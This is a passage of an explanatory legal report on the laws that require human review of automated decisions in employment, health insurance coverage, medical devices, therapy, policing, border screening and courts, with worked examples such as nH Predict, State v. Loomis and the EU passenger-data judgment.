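California's Senate Bill 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, applies to employers generally and takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the law, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must first corroborate its output with other information.

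Suppose a warehouse worker scans 560 items in an eight-hour shift, or 70 an hour, against a target of 100. Software recommends a written warning. If the manager issues it because of that figure alone, she breaks the rule. If she asks the shift supervisor, she may learn that the conveyor stopped for two hours. That would mean the worker scanned 560 items in six hours, or about 93 an hour, which makes the case for a warning much weaker. A second report from the same scanner could not have corroborated the first, because it would also have left out the stoppage.

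The act does not define "primarily". Suppose the manager also knows that the worker arrived late twice that month. Under one reading, she relied primarily on the software if the late arrivals alone would not have led to a warning. Under another, she did so if the recommendation carried more weight than everything else she considered, but that weight is hard to measure and easy to understate afterwards. Until a court or the legislature settles the question, employers do best to corroborate every recommendation that leads to discipline, which costs little compared with arguing in court about how much the software contributed.

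SB 947 requires an employer that relies mainly on software to find evidence that supports the output. This duty to corroborate adds to the three-part test for reviewers in California's privacy regulations, which a reviewer can pass with little evidence on file.

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. It set similar limits on discipline and dismissal but also required employers to notify workers about a wide range of automated tools. He objected that the restrictions were too broad and that employers would have to notify workers about even innocuous software. The new act is easier to comply with, but workers will struggle to enforce it if they never learn that software recommended giving them a warning.

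The rules in Connecticut's 2026 act can apply if the output was a substantial factor in the decision, even if it wasn't the primary one. The warehouse manager might therefore have no duty to corroborate in California, because the late arrivals weighed more than the system's recommendation, but the same recommendation would bring the decision under Connecticut's act.

### Employers' objections

Platforms reasonably argue that they have to act within minutes when someone has stolen a driver's account or a passenger reports an assault. Article 10(5) of the directive has no emergency exception, so a platform needs someone on duty. This is less of a burden than it sounds. If a platform with 20,000 couriers got 60 serious flags a day and each took ten minutes to check, the checks would take ten hours a day, although covering the nights would require more staff. Reviewers can check reports of violence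 first and leave suspicious detours until morning, when the courier can answer questions.

The need for speed is a much weaker reason to automate deactivations over low ratings. A rating falls over weeks, so the platform has time to warn the driver and read the complaints. Uber's own figure for 2021 is 126 drivers across Europe, or roughly one every three days. If so few people were affected, having somebody read each file would have taken very little staff time.

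Some customers give workers low ratings because of their accent or skin colour, and software that applies the same threshold to every average rating passes that prejudice on. Employers, like lenders, argue that software is more consistent than people, and some managers do have favourites, but applying a threshold consistently doesn't correct biased ratings. A reviewer who reads the customers' comments might notice the prejudice, and the employer can still use the threshold to decide when to review.

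Some evidence suggests that automated accusations are often wrong. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) cite a survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly half of those deactivated were later cleared. Both writers work for Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for stricter rules, and people with a grievance may be more willing to answer such a survey. The figure therefore cannot be used to estimate the error rate on any European platform, but it does show that some workers lost income over accusations that the platforms later dropped.

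The complaint about uncertainty is harder to answer. Writing for the employers' law firm Littler, Parekh and Bell say in *EU Platform Work Directive* that the stricter requirements for automated systems may be challenging in some countries. A platform active in 20 member states may face 20 versions of the human-decision requirement in Article 10(5), most of which do not exist yet. It can reduce the risk by adopting one procedure everywhere, in which a trained person sees the evidence and the worker's reply before any suspension. This would also give it a strong defence under Article 22. The platform still would not know whether it may lawfully cut a courier's shifts by 30%, because it is unclear whether such a cut counts as harm equivalent to a suspension.

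## Medical treatment and health coverage decisions

Ruth, who is 78, breaks her hip and moves from hospital to a nursing facility for rehabilitation. Her doctor thinks she needs four weeks there. Her insurer's software predicts 17 days, and on day 17 the insurer stops paying. The insurer has decided only what it will pay for and has left decisions about care to her doctor, but Ruth's treatment will still end if she cannot afford the bill.

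Different laws limit the automation of treatment and coverage decisions. Insurance law governs an insurer's refusal to pay for care, and the most detailed rules are American. Medical-device law and professional licensing determine whether software may diagnose or treat a patient.

### The component that needs a clinician

The insurer's decision about Ruth has at least four components.

| Question | Kind | Who may refuse on this ground in the US |
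|---|---|---|
| Is Ruth a member? | Finding of fact | Usually software |
| Does the facility belong to the insurer's network? | Finding of fact | Usually software |
| Does her policy cover this type of care? | Interpretation of the contract | Usually software, though unclear wording needs a person |
| Does she still need the care? | Evaluative standard: medical necessity | In a growing number of states, only a clinician |

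Most state laws on AI in coverage decisions apply only to decisions about medical necessity. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), by the health-policy research organisation KFF, notes that they do not necessarily cover administrative refusals, such as those made because the policy excludes the treatment. This gives insurers a reason to label refusals as administrative. Suppose a policy excludes cosmetic surgery and a woman requests a breast reduction for back pain. Whether the operation is cosmetic depends on the condition of her back, so a clinician should decide that even if the insurer calls the refusal an exclusion.

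### California's SB 1120

Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an insurer's software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care based even partly on medical necessity (AGORA, *California SB 1120*, 2024). Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may refuse care on those grounds. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The insurer must also give the provider the reviewer's name and direct telephone number.

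Automated approval is probably lawful. The act lets ordinary staff approve requests, and its ban on software lists only denial, delay and modification. One sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a licensed professional, which arguably includes approvals, but that sentence refers back to a subsection that covers only denials and modifications.

The word "delay" is harder to apply. Suppose software approves 700 of 1,000 requests immediately and sends the other 300 to clinicians. Those 300 patients wait longer because of the software's output, and the act does not settle whether that counts as delay. A court would probably treat the wait as ordinary review if the clinician answers within the statutory limit, normally five business days, or 72 hours in urgent cases.

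It makes sense to treat approvals and refusals differently, because an automated approval follows the judgement of the doctor who examined the patient and requested the care, while an automated refusal overrides the only clinician who has seen her. This distinction is older than the concern about AI. An Arkansas law of 2017, summarised in the *State AI Health Tracker*, lets a "qualified person" approve a request but allows only a physician to refuse one. However, automated approval can let through an operation the patient doesn't need, and the hospital that requested it may profit from it.

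### Individual circumstances in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US public insurance programme for older people and some disabled people. Members can get their cover from a private insurer, an arrangement called Medicare Advantage. Federal rules that took effect in 2024 require these insurers to judge medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances and to have a health professional review any refusal based on medical necessity.

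CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024) that an insurer may use an algorithm to help with a coverage decision. The insurer breaks the rules if the algorithm bases the decision on a larger data set instead of the patient's own history, her physician's recommendations or the clinical notes.

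One of the agency's examples closely matches Ruth's case. An insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but may not end payment based on that prediction alone. Somebody must first reassess the patient's condition and find that she no longer meets the requirements for the care. If she uses the fast appeal procedure, the insurer has to prove that ending payment was correct.

The agency also requires that any criteria insurers add to Medicare's own be public and fixed. Software that learned from past claims and gradually approved fewer days of care would therefore break the rules, even if a clinician signed each refusal.

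### The state laws of 2025 and 2026

Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws on AI in health insurance in 2025, according to WUSF's *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* (2026). Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven more, including Alabama's, which has been in force since October. The table uses Fox News for Arizona, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) for Colorado, and National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) for the other four states.

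| State | Refusals for medical necessity | Notable difference from California |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, passed 2025 | A physician reviews the case individually | Expressly requires "independent medical judgment" |
| Washington, from June 2026 | Only a licensed physician or health professional may refuse | Insurers report the percentage of refusals that AI aided |
| Iowa, from July 2026 | AI may do the first review but may not be the sole basis for refusal | The reviewer may rely partly on AI |
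| Colorado, from January 2027 | A competent clinician reviews and approves the refusal | Expressly allows AI to assist with "expedited approvals" |
| Georgia, from January 2027 | A clinician takes part in a review before AI may issue a refusal | AI may send the refusal after that review |
| Utah, from January 2027 | The reviewer exercises independent medical judgement | Bans sole reliance on a recommendation from any source |

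The main difference is between laws that require a clinician to make the decision and laws that only forbid AI from being its sole basis. A bill pending in Oklahoma in mid-2026 showed how weak the second approach can be. It would require a qualified person to review the decision, but Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) points out that it would not require independent judgement or stop the reviewer from relying on the AI's output. Utah's wording is better because it regulates how the reviewer reaches the decision.

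Indiana extended the idea to reduced payments. Insurers there may not rely solely on an automated tool to "downcode" a claim (pay for a cheaper service than the provider billed) on grounds of medical necessity. A person must first review the patient's medical record.

These laws do not cover many patients. A federal statute, ERISA, exempts employers' health plans from most state insurance law when the employer pays the medical claims itself. KFF reports that most workers with employer coverage are in such plans. ERISA requires "full and fair" review, but the federal government has not explained what this means for AI. The Department of Labor sued one claims administrator for refusing claims in bulk without assessing medical necessity in each. The case settled, with a compensation fund, so it produced no court ruling that binds other companies.

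The federal government may also try to override the state laws. President Trump's December 2025 executive order seeks to pre-empt most state regulation of AI, but the National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order cannot do this by itself. Congress could, so insurers should comply with the state laws and monitor any federal bill.

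### Cigna's batch refusals

In March 2023 the news outlet ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system the insurer Cigna used to check each claim against a list of the diagnoses for which it accepted a given test or procedure. The system put claims that did not match in a batch for a company doctor to refuse. According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

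Cigna replied that PxDx speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures and runs only after treatment, so it does not deny care. This is a fair point about delayed care, but a patient may still get an unexpected bill. Cigna also denies that the system is AI. WUSF reports that Cigna's chief executive, David Cordani, told Congress in January 2026 that AI is "never used for a denial".

That defence would matter more in Colorado than in California. Colorado's act applies to an "artificial intelligence system", which may not include software that compares two codes. California's act covers any "algorithm, or other software tool". California's act also specifies what the doctor must consider, and nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. Under a law that bans only sole reliance on AI, Cigna could argue that the doctor's signature was enough.

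Patients suing Cigna in federal court in California asked on 30 October 2026 to represent a class of 3 million members, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026).

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023, claiming that the insurer used nH Predict, a tool made by its subsidiary naviHealth, in place of doctors. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, a critical commentary, explains that the tool compares a patient with about six million earlier patients to predict how many days of care the patient should need. It describes internal documents that set a 2023 target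 of keeping stays within 1% of the prediction. Staff who missed the target risked discipline.

One percent of a predicted 17-day stay is about four hours. If managers applied the target that strictly to each patient, reviewers could not have given much weight to a slow recovery. The target is therefore stronger evidence against meaningful human involvement than the tool is.

The best-known figure in the case, the complaint's allegation that patients won about 90% of appeals, is weaker evidence, though many people now repeat it as the tool's "error rate". The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. People with strong cases are also more likely to appeal. The same commentary reports that insurers reversed 97% of appealed refusals in nursing-facility cases that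 naviHealth processed, compared with about 95% of all such appeals. Both rates are alarming, but the small gap between them suggests that the problem goes beyond one tool.

UnitedHealth says its nH Predict tool helps staff and families plan care and does not make coverage decisions. In the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, the magistrate judge left that dispute for later. The remaining claims, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, rest on the insurer's documents, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide. The judge cited a Senate report finding that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. She ordered the company to hand over documents on the tool's purpose and on staff incentives,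 but not its source code or data.

The court has not decided whether the tool replaced doctors. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for a class action and set December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Those dates may have changed, because on 1 September the court let UnitedHealth amend its defence and told both sides to propose new deadlines (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth wanted to add the filed-rate defence, which stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price approved by a regulator. The plaintiffs had objected that the request came more than a year late (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026).

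### Medicare's WISeR trial

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required approval before treatment. In January 2026 it began a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Services Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to review requests for selected services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. Software can support an approval, but only a licensed clinician can recommend against payment.

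The companies receive a share of the money their reviews save, so they earn more when their clinicians refuse more often. This is a reason to distrust the human review even if every clinician is qualified. Medicare can adjust the payments for quality, but only if it can detect wrong refusals.

KFF's May 2026 comparison described the trial but gave no results. Savings alone would not show that the trial works, because wrong refusals save money too. Medicare would need to have a second clinician review a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed, and would also need to measure how long patients waited.

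### When a device may diagnose alone

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first device that could give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image or the result. It detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. An assistant photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers her to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result. The authorisation covered adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with retinopathy.

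The FDA has since cleared other autonomous tests for the same disease, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. It has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but most of them assist a clinician, who still makes the diagnosis. Europe has allowed more autonomy in a few areas. ChestLink, certified in 2022, can report on chest X-rays with no abnormalities, and DERM, certified for autonomous use in 2025, assesses skin lesions for cancer.

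In a trial with 900 people, IDx-DR detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of those without it. If a clinic tested 1,000 people with diabetes, 100 of whom had more than mild disease, the device would detect about 87 of them and miss about 13. It would also refer about 90 people without it, so only about half of the 177 people referred would have it.

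These results are good enough for a screening test, because a healthy person who is referred loses only an afternoon seeing a specialist, and most people whose disease is missed will be tested again in a year. They would be unacceptable if a positive result led directly to laser treatment. The device can work alone partly because a doctor examines the patient before anything irreversible happens.

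The test is also limited to one question, and researchers can check the answer because experts can grade the same eyes independently. Treatment choices can rarely be checked this way. Suppose Ruth could have a second hip operation that might let her climb stairs again but carries a serious risk at her age. Some patients would accept that risk to return to their own flat, while others would rather move to the ground floor. Software can estimate the risk, but the choice depends on what Ruth wants, and she has a legal right to refuse the operation.

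Some treatment steps are narrow enough to automate. In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which software from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for common long-term medicines. A doctor has already chosen the medicine, so the software only has to decide whether anything has changed. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software works alone.

### European device law and licensing

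The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires companies selling diagnostic software to state the software's intended purpose. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment falls at least into class IIa, so an independent body must assess it. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A company that certifies its software as an aid to doctors therefore cannot market it as a replacement for them without new evidence and a new assessment.

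Certification allows the company to sell the device, but national law determines who may diagnose, prescribe and operate. In Germany, for example, the treating clinician or a suitably trained colleague must explain a treatment orally before the patient consents, so a clinic cannot leave that conversation to software.

The two bodies of law can conflict. ChestLink's certificate covers reports that no radiologist has read, but the EU's radiation-protection directive makes a practitioner responsible for each medical X-ray, including the clinical evaluation of the result. A hospital should ask its national authority whether an unread report satisfies that rule. If nobody reviews a result that significantly affects the patient, the hospital also has to meet the GDPR's stricter rule for automated decisions based on health data.

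### AI in therapy

Illinois used licensing law to limit AI in psychotherapy. Its act of August 2025 prohibits anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but needs the client's written consent before using it on a recorded or transcribed session. Professionals may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions, but they may let it draft a treatment plan if they review and approve it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

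Unlike the eye test, therapy has no separate diagnostic step that software could complete before a person takes over. A therapist who hears a client joke about not being around next summer has to decide at once whether to ask about suicide, and what she says next is part of the treatment. Researchers could test whether a chatbot reduces symptoms of depression over eight weeks, but the Illinois act makes no exception for one that does. The act may therefore keep a useful service from people who cannot find or afford a therapist.

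From January 2027, Colorado's House Bill 26-1139 forbids insurers to cover psychotherapy conducted by an AI system. Residents could still pay for it themselves if other laws allow companies to offer it. Other states regulate chatbots directly. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counts seven states that passed laws on consumer chatbots in 2026, many with provisions on mental health.

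The Illinois act exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. A company might therefore sell a chatbot as a "wellness companion" and argue that the act does not apply, even though users may tell it what they would tell a therapist. The state would then have to decide from the conversations whether the company was providing therapy.

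## Police, border and court decisions

When the police use personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, the EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 applies instead of the GDPR. Its Article 11 allows solely automated decisions on fewer grounds than Article 22 of the GDPR. But police and border software usually picks out a person for an officer to examine rather than making the decision alone, so the rules on what the officer must do next often matter more than the rule against full automation.

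### Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive

Suppose a camera outside a football stadium matches a supporter's face with a photograph of a fight, and police software bans him from matches for the rest of the season. Article 11, as reproduced by Better Regulation, requires member states to prohibit such a decision unless an EU or national law authorises it and gives him at least the right to obtain human intervention.

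| | Article 22 GDPR | Article 11 of the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for full automation | Contract, authorising law or explicit consent | Authorising law only |
| Effects covered | Legal or similarly significant | Adverse legal, or significant |
| Human intervention | A right under contract or consent; an authorising law sets its own safeguards | The authorising law must provide it |
| Special-category data | Explicit consent or substantial public interest, with safeguards | Suitable safeguards |
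| Profiling that discriminates on the basis of special-category data | No separate ban in the article | Banned |
| Legal force | Applies directly | Depends on national law |

Leaving out consent makes sense because people in a police station may feel pressure to agree so they can go home sooner. But Article 11 does not require an officer to act before the ban takes effect, so a national law could let software impose it and leave the supporter to ask for a review while he misses matches.

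British police also used to need a law that required or authorised any solely automated decision they made. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed this requirement, much as it did for companies, and the ICO has marked its guidance on the old rule as under review.

In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, Palmiotto (2024) argues that the legal definitions do not cover systems that assist migration officials instead of replacing them. If an officer stops everyone the software flags, a court might extend the SCHUFA judgment's reasoning to the flag itself, but that judgment interpreted the GDPR. EU law on air passengers avoids the problem by regulating the software's match directly.

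### The passenger-data judgment

Under the Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive of 2016, airlines send booking data for flights into and out of the EU to a police unit in each country. The unit's software compares the data with databases, such as lists of wanted people, and with preset criteria. One criterion might combine a certain route, a late booking and a very short stay because drug couriers often travel that way. European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* notes that staff must individually review every match "by non-automated means".

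A Belgian human-rights organisation challenged Belgium's law implementing the EU Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU upheld the directive but limited how authorities may use it. The software may only check passenger data against databases of people or objects that the authorities are looking for or have an alert on. The criteria used to flag passengers must be targeted and proportionate, take account of circumstances that point towards or away from guilt, and not discriminate, even indirectly.

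The judges also set requirements for the human review. According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, member states must give officers clear and objective criteria for verifying a match. Officers must check whether the passenger may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing discriminated against her. They must document the review, and if it contradicts the match, the authorities should prefer the review. The passenger must be able to decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether to go to court.

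The CJEU also excluded self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria or their weights without human intervention and review, partly because the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. Another reason is that nobody may be able to explain why an opaque system flagged a passenger, which would deprive her of an effective remedy.

As under the French rule on learning systems, a model that the unit freezes and approves before use may still be lawful if the unit can explain the model's results. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament who welcomed the limits, reads the judgment more strictly. In his press release *Court ruling on passenger data*, he says it excludes any "black box" model that assigns a risk value. His reading goes further than what the Court said about self-learning, but it fits the Court's concern about remedies.

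### Five false matches in six

The Court noted that at least five out of six people the software flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches, and it treated this as a reason to insist on human review. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* treats the same figure as ample evidence that the system is unsuitable.

Suppose the software flags 600 passengers, of whom 500 are false matches and 100 are genuine. An officer correctly clears 90% of the false matches and confirms 95% of the genuine ones. She then passes on 145 people, of whom 50, or about a third, are false matches. To bring that share below 10%, she would have to clear about 98% of the false matches. At ten minutes per file, the review takes 100 hours, and a unit that allows her only 25 will probably get worse results.

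An officer reviewing a passenger match should start by assuming it is wrong. If the software requires a written reason to clear the passenger but only a click to confirm the match, it encourages officers to confirm false matches, which is the more likely mistake.

The official figure does not measure how well officers review matches, because it counts every match they confirm as correct, even if it identifies the wrong person. The Court also did not say how many false matches would make a system disproportionate (Verfassungsblog, 2023), so a member state cannot calculate in advance whether its error rate is acceptable.

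### The EU's travel authorisation system

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will screen visa-exempt visitors before they travel, but it is not yet operating. In August, Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported an indefinite delay. In mid-November, the official website still listed no launch date and accepted no applications, according to Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe*. The Czech embassy in Ottawa expected a start in 2027, and a Polish newspaper reported that the Polish government was planning for April to June.

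A traveller applying for EU travel authorisation will fill in an online form. Software will compare the answers with EU, Europol and Interpol databases, a watchlist of suspects and a set of risk indicators. If it finds no match, it will issue the authorisation without anyone reading the form. This automatic approval has a legal effect, but the EU regulation allows it.

If the software finds a match, a central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, has up to 12 hours to check whether the data correspond. The unit deletes false matches, and if no match remains, the software issues the authorisation. The Belgian Constitutional Court (2025) explains that a confirmed match, or remaining doubt about the applicant's identity, sends the file to an officer in a national unit. Answering "yes" to one of the form's questions about convictions, stays in conflict zones and orders to leave a country also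 sends the file to an officer. The officer normally has to decide within 96 hours of the application.

How much the officer can decide depends on the match. *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) requires her to refuse Daniel's application if the EU's police and border database lists his passport as stolen or contains an entry ban against him. Suppose he reported the passport stolen in Spain and later found it in his luggage. Even if the officer believes him, she must refuse while the alert remains. She can only usefully check whether the alert concerns his passport, so he needs to have the alert removed or apply with a new passport.

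For most other matches, the officer assesses the risk and decides whether to refuse. She may never refuse automatically because of a risk indicator, and she must record her reasons. If she consults another member state whose data caused the match and it gives a negative opinion, she has to refuse, even if she disagrees. If that state does not answer within 60 hours, its opinion counts as positive. She may go against a negative opinion from Europol if she explains why.

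ETIAS risk indicators combine characteristics such as age range, sex, nationality, city of residence, education and occupation. Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* (2026) reports that the system's fundamental-rights board warned against using nationality and place of residence, because they can stand in for race or ethnic origin. The board gave the example of a resident of Detroit, where most people are Black. An officer who sees only that an applicant fits such a pattern has nothing specific to that person to assess, but can request documents and, as a last resort, hold an interview.

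Statewatch, which campaigns against this kind of surveillance, also reports plans to allow AI in ETIAS. The passenger-data judgment does not automatically prohibit this, because the court was interpreting a different law, but its argument about effective remedies also applies to a traveller whom ETIAS refuses. Statewatch adds that the AI Act's requirements will not apply until the end of 2030 to EU information systems operating before 2 August 2027. A launch in spring 2027 would fall within that exemption.

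The regulation is also being challenged in the CJEU. In *Case C-846/25, Ligue des droits humains* (2026), the Belgian Constitutional Court asks whether the regulation defines "security risk" precisely enough. eucrim's *Case C-846/25* also lists AI screening without predefined criteria among the issues, but the question in the Official Journal covers only the definition, so a ruling might leave the use of AI unsettled.

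### Predicting crime and identifying faces

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI that assesses or predicts the risk that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. A police force may not use AI to rank residents by their likelihood of committing burglary based only on their addresses, debts and family circumstances, even if an officer reviews the ranking. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. An investigator who has fingerprints from a broken window may use AI to help assess the evidence against a suspect.

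The word "solely" creates the same difficulty here as in the GDPR. A supplier might add old convictions to the profile and argue that the prediction now rests on facts. That argument is weak if the software uses the convictions only as another way to predict behaviour, but the wording leaves open whether it would succeed.

Remote biometric identification includes searching a police database for a face captured by a street camera. Article 14(5) of the Act requires two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to confirm such a match separately before anyone acts on it. This requirement is among the high-risk duties that the EU has postponed, and it does not cover one-to-one checks, such as comparing a traveller with her passport photograph. National or EU law may also waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is considered disproportionate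 under that law, which could exempt most of the authorities that use such systems. Even where the requirement is waived, the Act forbids police to take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

A second reviewer helps more if she works independently. Suppose software produces 1,000 false matches and one officer wrongly confirms 100 of them, or 10%. If a second officer with the same error rate checks those 100 without knowing the first officer's answers, 10 mistakes remain. If she sees the answers and copies them half the time, about 55 remain.

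Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for stealing watches, after software matched a blurred image from the shop's camera with his driving-licence photograph. A security contractor who had only watched the video then picked him out of a set of photographs. Her human judgement added no new evidence because she compared the same images as the software. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a facial-recognition result alone, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one.

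### Four kinds of court work

Software can do much of a court's work without affecting the judge's decision, but the same tool can also be used for tasks that do affect it.

| Work | Example | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical | Scheduling hearings; removing names from published rulings | Correct mistakes that affect a party |
| Research | Finding earlier rulings; summarising documents | Read and verify the sources |
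| Risk score | Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend | Decide what weight, if any, it deserves |
| Judgment | Believing a witness; choosing a sentence | Decide and give reasons |

The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk if courts use them to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply law to facts. Recital 61 excludes purely ancillary administrative work and states that final decision-making must remain "a human-driven activity". But no article of the Act expressly bans an AI judge, and a recital cannot create a ban. The right to an independent and impartial tribunal, in the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, is a stronger obstacle, as are constitutions that entrust judging to judges.

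Summarising documents usually counts as research, but a summary can influence the judgment if it leaves out one side's best point. In *Evans v HMRC*, a British tax case of 2025, Judge Christopher McNall disclosed that he had used an AI assistant to summarise the documents. He checked the summaries, did not use the tool for legal research and said that the evaluation of the arguments was entirely his own. The dispute was about the disclosure of documents, and he decided it without a hearing and without needing to assess anyone's honesty. British judicial guidance from the same year accepts AI for summaries if the judge checks them, but advises against using it for legal research or analysis.

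In 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that contained serious errors. Staff had used AI tools to help draft them, and although a judge had signed each order, nobody had checked the drafts properly before publication.

### Risk scores and State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had been the driver in a shooting, which he denied. A report for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that compares a defendant with other offenders. COMPAS rated Loomis a high risk, and the judge mentioned the scores when he sentenced him to six years in prison.

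In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence that Loomis had challenged over the use of a computer-generated risk score. He argued that he could not challenge the score because its formula was a trade secret, that it described a group instead of him, and that it took account of his sex. The court held that judges may consider such a score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determining factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence, and the report containing the score must warn of the program's limits, including that studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.

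These conditions are hard to enforce. The sentencing judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. That may be true, but nobody could test it, because most files contain enough other facts to justify a sentence after the judge has seen the score. A more reliable method would be for judges to record a provisional sentence before seeing the score, then explain any change. This would also show whether the score is useful, since judges who never change their minds after seeing it don't need it.

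The French ban on personality profiles in court protects defendants from scores like the one given to Loomis. But when a judge wrongly thinks someone is dangerous, the ban also excludes a score that would persuade her to release them.

### Small claims and traffic penalties

The case for automation is strongest where the sums are small and most people do not dispute them. Suppose a court receives 10,000 claims a year for unpaid bills and 8,000 defendants never reply. Having a judge sign 8,000 identical orders delays the other 2,000 cases and adds almost nothing. Germany allows courts to process payment orders by machine. The court does not examine whether the debt exists, but the debtor has two weeks to object, after which the dispute can go to an ordinary court.

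Silence does not prove that someone owes the money, though. If 5% of the 8,000 never received the letter, the software would issue orders against 400 people who had no chance to answer. A judge who read the files would probably miss them too, because each file contains only the creditor's account. Proof of delivery and an easy way to reopen the case would protect these people better than a judge's signature.

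When a claim is disputed, somebody has to weigh the evidence. For example, if a buyer says that her sofa sagged after a month and the shop blames her children, somebody has to decide whether the sofa was of satisfactory quality. Software could propose a settlement, but either side should be able to refuse it and have a judge decide.

Speeding fines are easier to automate because the law fixes the limit and often the amount. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that an administrative authority may impose penalties for minor traffic offences, as long as the person can challenge them in a court that offers full fair-trial guarantees. A fine of 60 euros can therefore go out automatically. A person should decide whether to impose a driving ban that would make a courier lose his job, and should also decide cases in which the driver says he was taking an injured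 child to hospital.

Requiring a person to approve each decision has not always protected people in minor cases. Magistrates in England issued an estimated 74,000 convictions for rail fare offences under a fast procedure in which one magistrate decides on paper. In 2024 the chief magistrate declared the convictions void because the train companies had no power to use that procedure for those offences. The magistrates had looked at the files one at a time, but the same mistake affected every case. A lawyer could have prevented it by checking the procedure once, before the first case.

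Objecting also has to be cheap. If a driver must pay a 50-euro court fee and lose a day's wages to contest a 60-euro fine, he will probably pay even when the camera misread his number plate. The authority could then mistake a low rate of objections for a low rate of errors. It can check by having someone examine a random sample of uncontested fines.

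## Designing human review that satisfies the law and catches errors

Most of the laws discussed so far require a human reviewer but don't specify how to carry out the review. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act give more detail. They divide responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If the municipal credit bank buys its scoring system, the supplier is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

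### What the provider must build and the deployer must do

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For instance, the provider might program the screen to hide the score until the officer has recorded her own view, or instruct the bank to check a sample of refusals every month. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

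The system must also enable the people who oversee it to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

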